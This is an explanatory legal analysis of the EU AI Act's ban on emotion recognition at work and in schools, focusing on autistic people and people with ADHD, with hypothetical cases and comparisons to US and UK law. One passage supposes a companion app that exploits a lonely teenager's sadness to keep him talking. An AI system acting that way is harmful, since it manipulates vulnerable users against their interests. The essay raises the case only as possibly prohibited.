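The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in workplaces and education among the nine practices that the Act bans. This ban took effect in February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

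In 2025, the Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the bans. They aren't binding, and courts will have the final say, but regulators are likely to follow them. The Commission's two main reasons for the ban are the weak science behind emotion recognition and the power that employers and schools have over people. It cites Barrett and colleagues for the scientific doubts, and the 2006 paper by el Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen for the possible benefits.

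The ban applies only if someone sells, introduces or uses an AI system that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education, without a medical or safety reason. Biometric data can come from a person's face, voice, movements, heartbeat or typing rhythm. The ban applies even if the system doesn't identify the person.

The Commission interprets "emotions" broadly to include intentions, but not physical states such as pain and tiredness. It also interprets "workplace" broadly to include volunteers, self-employed people and job applicants, so the ban covers emotion recognition in video interviews. In education, the ban applies to students of any age, online lessons and admissions.

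The Commission's examples show how small a change can make a system illegal.

| Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|
| Counting how often a newsreader smiles | Concluding from a frown that an employee is unhappy |
| Inferring emotion from the words of a text | Inferring emotion from how someone types |
| Detecting anger in a call centre's customers | Detecting anger in its employees |
| Tracking eye movements to catch cheating in an online exam | Using the same system to detect anxiety |
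| A language app with emotion recognition that a student chooses | The same app when a school requires it |

The first row leaves a gap, because an employer could count smiles without naming an emotion and then reward the staff who smile most. Autistic employees who smile less would lose out, and the count might be inaccurate. Scientific American describes a test in which Carsten Schwemmer and colleagues ran photographs of members of the US Congress through commercial software. The researchers thought that 86% of the men and 91% of the women were smiling. Google's service labelled more than 90% of the women as smiling, but fewer than 25% of the men.

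An employer that counted smiles to judge how friendly or happy staff were would probably break the ban, because the Commission says the ban covers using visible expressions to infer emotions. But the employer could claim it was only counting smiles, and an employee would find it hard to prove otherwise.

The law is more lenient about training. A call centre may use emotion recognition to train employees if the human resources department doesn't see the results and the results don't affect anyone's job. This could allow tools such as the one in *Multimodal Job Interview Simulator for Training of Autistic Individuals*, which uses several kinds of data to analyse the emotional side of autistic people's difficulties with interviews. An employer that used the same simulator to choose between candidates would break the law.

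### The exceptions and the autism example

The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. It defines therapeutic use as the use of a medical device with a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. It defines safety as protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. The employer or school must have an explicit need for the system, limit its use to what is strictly necessary, and check whether something less intrusive would work. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion first. Nobody may use the data for another purpose.

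General checks on wellbeing don't qualify for an exemption, even if the employer means well. The Commission says systems that detect burnout or depression at work or in education remain illegal. An employer may not measure employees' anxiety or boredom unless stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machinery. A call centre that gave its whole team stress-detecting wristbands would probably break the law even if no manager had yet looked at the readings.

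The Commission says that employers and schools may use emotion recognition for medical reasons to assist autistic employees or students, and to improve accessibility for blind or deaf people. In a footnote, it adds that such systems could help someone understand the emotions of "colleagues etc."

This example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission ties therapeutic use to CE-marked medical devices, but an autistic employee might want to use an ordinary phone app. The app would be illegal at work on a strict reading, but could be allowed if assistance is a separate kind of medical reason that doesn't require a medical device. The guidelines are unclear on this, so a cautious employer would probably refuse the app.

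The footnote also concerns reading other people's emotions, whereas Daniel's wristband reads its wearer's. So does the sensor in *Support for Employees with ASD in the Workplace*, a preliminary study of measuring skin resistance to support autistic employees. The main text is broad enough to cover such tools, since it refers simply to assisting people with autism. A CE-marked band whose readings only Daniel can see would be much easier to justify than one with a dashboard for his manager.

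The Commission's guidelines on emotion recognition don't mention ADHD. The medical exception isn't limited to particular diagnoses, so a tool for ADHD could qualify, but its developer would find less support in the guidelines. Such tools are also likely to deal with attention, and the Commission gives inferring students' interest and attention as an example of a banned use. A school that wanted to help one pupil with ADHD would need to show that the tool served a medical purpose for that pupil and wasn't a general check on concentration.

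The EU's exception for medical reasons has another drawback. Autistic people may have to present their need for help as medical, though many don't regard autism as an illness. They may also have to disclose their diagnosis to an employer to be allowed the tool. Katirai cites a similar argument by Ferraro, that limiting emotion recognition to people without such vulnerabilities would be "untenable" because people would have to disclose medical information to show which group they were in.

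EU countries can also set stricter rules. The Commission gives the example of a national law that bans emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. Under such a law, an autistic employee who was allowed to use a tool in one country could lose it after moving to another.

### Glasses that read colleagues

Priya, an imaginary autistic engineer in Dublin, wants to wear glasses that tell her when a colleague in a meeting looks confused or annoyed. The glasses would infer employees' emotions in a workplace, so the ban applies unless she qualifies for an exception. Her purpose is almost identical to the one described in the Commission's footnote.

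The main obstacle is the CE mark. If the strict reading is right, Priya needs glasses that a manufacturer has certified as a medical device, but no consumer version of the Stanford glasses seems to be on sale. The law might then permit her to use such glasses when none are legally available. Buying the glasses herself probably wouldn't help, because the Act's duties for people who use AI systems exclude personal, non-professional activity, and a meeting at work is professional.

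According to the European Commission, since August 2026 anyone who deploys emotion recognition has had to inform the people exposed to it, which here includes Priya's colleagues. Telling them "Priya's glasses are reading your emotions" might reveal that she is autistic. The company could instead tell everyone that some employees may use assistive glasses in meetings, and let people ask for the glasses to be turned off.

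The glasses should also delete each reading after a few seconds, so that there is no log for an employer to request. Suppose they kept a log instead, and Priya's manager asked for it after an argument because the glasses had labelled a colleague "angry" four times. Using the log in a disciplinary case would break the rule against using the data for another purpose. It would also punish the colleague on the basis of software that may be bad at recognising anger.

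With these limits, Priya has a reasonable case for using the glasses. The exception would be more useful if the Commission said plainly whether she needs a certified medical device.

### A classroom attention monitor

In the EU, it is illegal for a school to use a camera that infers how interested and attentive each pupil is from faces or other biometric data and shows the teacher a score, because this matches the Commission's example of a banned use. Telling the pupils about the camera wouldn't make it legal, since notice alone doesn't make a use lawful, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. The ban also has no exception for parental consent.

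The school would find it hard to argue that using a camera to watch 30 children is strictly necessary to help two pupils with ADHD, especially if a teacher could ask the two how they are getting on. It would have a better argument for a certified device that one pupil uses as part of his treatment and that doesn't send scores to his teacher.

The developer might instead say that the camera only tracks where pupils look. The Commission accepts eye tracking to detect cheating because the tracking doesn't infer emotions, so a camera described only as a gaze tracker might also escape the ban. Its scores would still be just as unfair to a pupil who listens while looking out of the window.

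The same pupil may choose to use an app at home that detects when he is frustrated with his homework. But the ban applies there too if his school requires him to use the app.

### A wristband that predicts aggression

A special school wants an autistic 14-year-old to wear a band that warns staff when he may be about to hit someone. The school would probably fail if it argued that the band predicts behaviour, not emotion, because the Commission's examples of emotion recognition include inferring from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent. A heartbeat also counts as biometric data. The school might still have an argument if the band makes a purely statistical forecast of hitting and never estimates a mental state.

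The school might qualify for the exception, because preventing injuries is a safety reason. It would have to show that it needs the band and that less intrusive measures, such as a quieter room or an extra member of staff, wouldn't be enough. It would also need some evidence that the band works. If the band missed nearly all aggression, as the New York classroom model did when it had to tell behaviours apart, the school would struggle to show that the band was necessary for safety.

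If the school gets permission, it may use the alerts only to keep people safe. It couldn't use a month of "agitated" readings to justify excluding the boy, or pass them to a college he applies to. The legal risk would be lower in a hospital or clinic, because the Commission says the ban doesn't cover medical practitioners who use emotion recognition during an examination. A school that bought the same equipment would need to rely on an exception.

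### Rules for tools that remain legal

Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal in the EU, but the AI Act classes it as high-risk. Developers will have to assess and reduce the risks, make sure the system is accurate enough for its purpose, and allow a person to oversee it. The EU delayed these duties in July 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table gives the new dates for high-risk systems, taken from the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and earlier dates that matter for emotion recognition.

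| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities, including older ones |

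A wristband could be both an emotion-recognition system and a medical device. On a plain reading, both dates would apply, so its manufacturer should prepare for the earlier one.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management. It makes sense not to demand compliance before companies know what it involves, but people will have to wait another 16 months for the protection.

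Some products may never have to comply with the high-risk duties. If a private company puts a mood-tracking watch on the market before December 2027, the duties apply only if the company later changes its design significantly. A watch on sale in 2028 may therefore not meet the new requirements, and buyers will need to check when it first went on sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, give the example of a smartwatch that infers someone's mood from their voice or heart rate and suggests how to feel better. Under the draft, the watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result, and adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically remove it from that category. Secure Privacy, a company that publishes advice on AI compliance, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the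 end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

There is some justification for including watches that show readings only to the wearer. A person with alexithymia may rely on the watch to identify their feelings, and a wrong reading could mislead them badly. But the rule makes little allowance for developers who keep readings private, although privacy is one of the best protections available. It puts these watches in the same category as those that send every reading to a parent.

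The definition does benefit developers who avoid naming emotions. A watch that reports "your pulse is higher than usual" and leaves the wearer to work out why probably isn't an emotion-recognition system. Hernandez and colleagues recommended this kind of message because it is less likely to mislead people, and products that use it may now also be cheaper to sell.

The AI Act doesn't specifically class text-only chatbots as high-risk, but a companion app that infers emotion from someone's voice could qualify. The Act also bans AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. This ban applies at home too, so it might cover a companion app that detects a lonely teenager's sadness and uses it to keep him talking.

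Selling emotion readings to other organisations could break the ban on social scoring. The Commission says the ban can apply when someone scores people's behaviour or characteristics over time and the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting, even if a different organisation produced the score. An insurer that charged a family more because of a boy's "agitated" readings at school might therefore be breaking the law, depending on what the readings measured and whether other laws allowed the insurer to use them.

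One of the July amendments could help autistic people and people with ADHD more directly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus gives more developers a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, provided this use is strictly necessary and they protect the data. A developer could use information about users' diagnoses to check whether a system gives more false alarms for people with ADHD, but the amendment doesn't require anyone to do so.

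### Disability law in the United States and the United Kingdom

The EU tries to keep most emotion recognition out of schools and workplaces, while American and British disability law mainly helps people challenge how an employer or school has used it.

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers with at least 15 employees from using a selection test that screens out disabled people, unless the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The Act also restricts medical examinations at work, which could include some uses of body sensors. An autistic candidate rejected for a flat expression might have a good case, but she would have to find out that software had scored her face and show that the score screened her out because of her disability.

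The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, protects people from unfavourable treatment because of something that arises from a disability, unless the employer can justify it. Daniel could argue that his "stressed" readings arose from the way he rocks while listening. This protection doesn't apply if the employer didn't know about his disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, so keeping a diagnosis private can weaken a later claim.

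Both countries also require employers to make reasonable changes for disabled employees. Priya could ask for the glasses on this basis in London or New York, and her employer would have to consider the request seriously. EU law imposes a similar duty, but an employer there couldn't meet it with a tool that the AI Act bans.

The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the American law on special education, lists ADHD among the conditions that can entitle a child to support, whereas the Commission's guidelines do not name it. Before removing a disabled pupil for more than ten school days for breaking its rules, a school must generally review whether the disability caused the behaviour. A wristband's record could help the pupil by showing that he was already agitated, or hurt him by making him look dangerous. Under a separate law on education records, parents can inspect the record and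 ask the school to correct it if it is misleading.

British schools could once exclude autistic pupils for aggression more freely, because the rules didn't treat a "tendency to physical abuse" as a disability. In 2018, a tribunal judge ruled that this exception breached the human rights of children whose aggression resulted from a recognised condition. A school in England that excluded the boy with the wristband would now have to be ready to justify its decision, including any reliance on the band's readings.

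### Biometric data and medical devices

Illinois has one of the strictest biometric privacy laws in the United States, but it has gaps that matter for emotion recognition. The law requires companies to get a written release before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue companies that break it. It doesn't list heart rate or sweating, so it could cover a camera that scans faces but not a wristband that measures those signals. It also exempts state and local government, including public schools, and lets employers make signing the release a condition of the job.

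In Illinois, employers who use AI to analyse video interviews must tell candidates, explain how the AI works and get their consent. Since January 2026, employers have also had to tell people about any use of AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. Candidates who know about the software can object, but they may fear that they won't get the job if they do.

In the UK, biometric data get special protection only when an organisation uses them to identify someone, and an organisation may not need to identify people to detect boredom with a camera. Katirai notes a similar gap in the EU's data protection law, on which UK law is based. Readings about an autistic person's distress may still count as health data, which do get special protection.

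In 2022, the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations that emotion recognition technology was immature and could discriminate against people. In 2024, it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, partly because the company hadn't offered them a clear alternative. The same reasoning would also apply to emotion recognition, for example if an employer made everyone wear a stress-detecting band.

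Medical device law in the US and the UK depends largely on what a manufacturer says its product is for. A company that sells a wristband to treat a condition or predict its symptoms must generally satisfy the Food and Drug Administration or the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, respectively. If it sells similar hardware for relaxation or general wellness, it may avoid most of these rules. A school could therefore buy a "wellness" band that no medical regulator has assessed and use it to predict a pupil's outbursts.

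US and EU rules create opposite incentives for how a device is labelled. An American company may prefer to call its band a wellness product to avoid medical regulation. In the EU, that label would make it harder for a school or employer to justify using the band, because general wellbeing isn't a medical reason and the exception for therapeutic use requires a certified device.

### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

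In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that restricts AI in therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's consent, for some other support. But they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or "detect emotions or mental states". The state can fine someone up to $10,000 for each violation.

The wording on emotions is broad, with no exception for a system that works well, a client who asks for it, or a therapist who checks every reading. A therapist in Chicago who used a heart-rate band to help an autistic client with alexithymia recognise panic could break the law if the software labelled the client "anxious". Showing the client his pulse and discussing it with him would be legally safer. It is less clear how the law applies to behaviour analysts who use agitation sensors with autistic children,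 because that depends on whether their work legally counts as therapy.

Illinois legislators had good reason to worry about unlicensed chatbots that present themselves as therapists, but their therapy law also restricts emotion detection by trained professionals, who may be best placed to notice when a reading is wrong. The law does not stop an employer or a teacher from using the same software to monitor the same person. The EU takes almost the opposite approach, banning most uses at work and in education but making an exception for medical ones.
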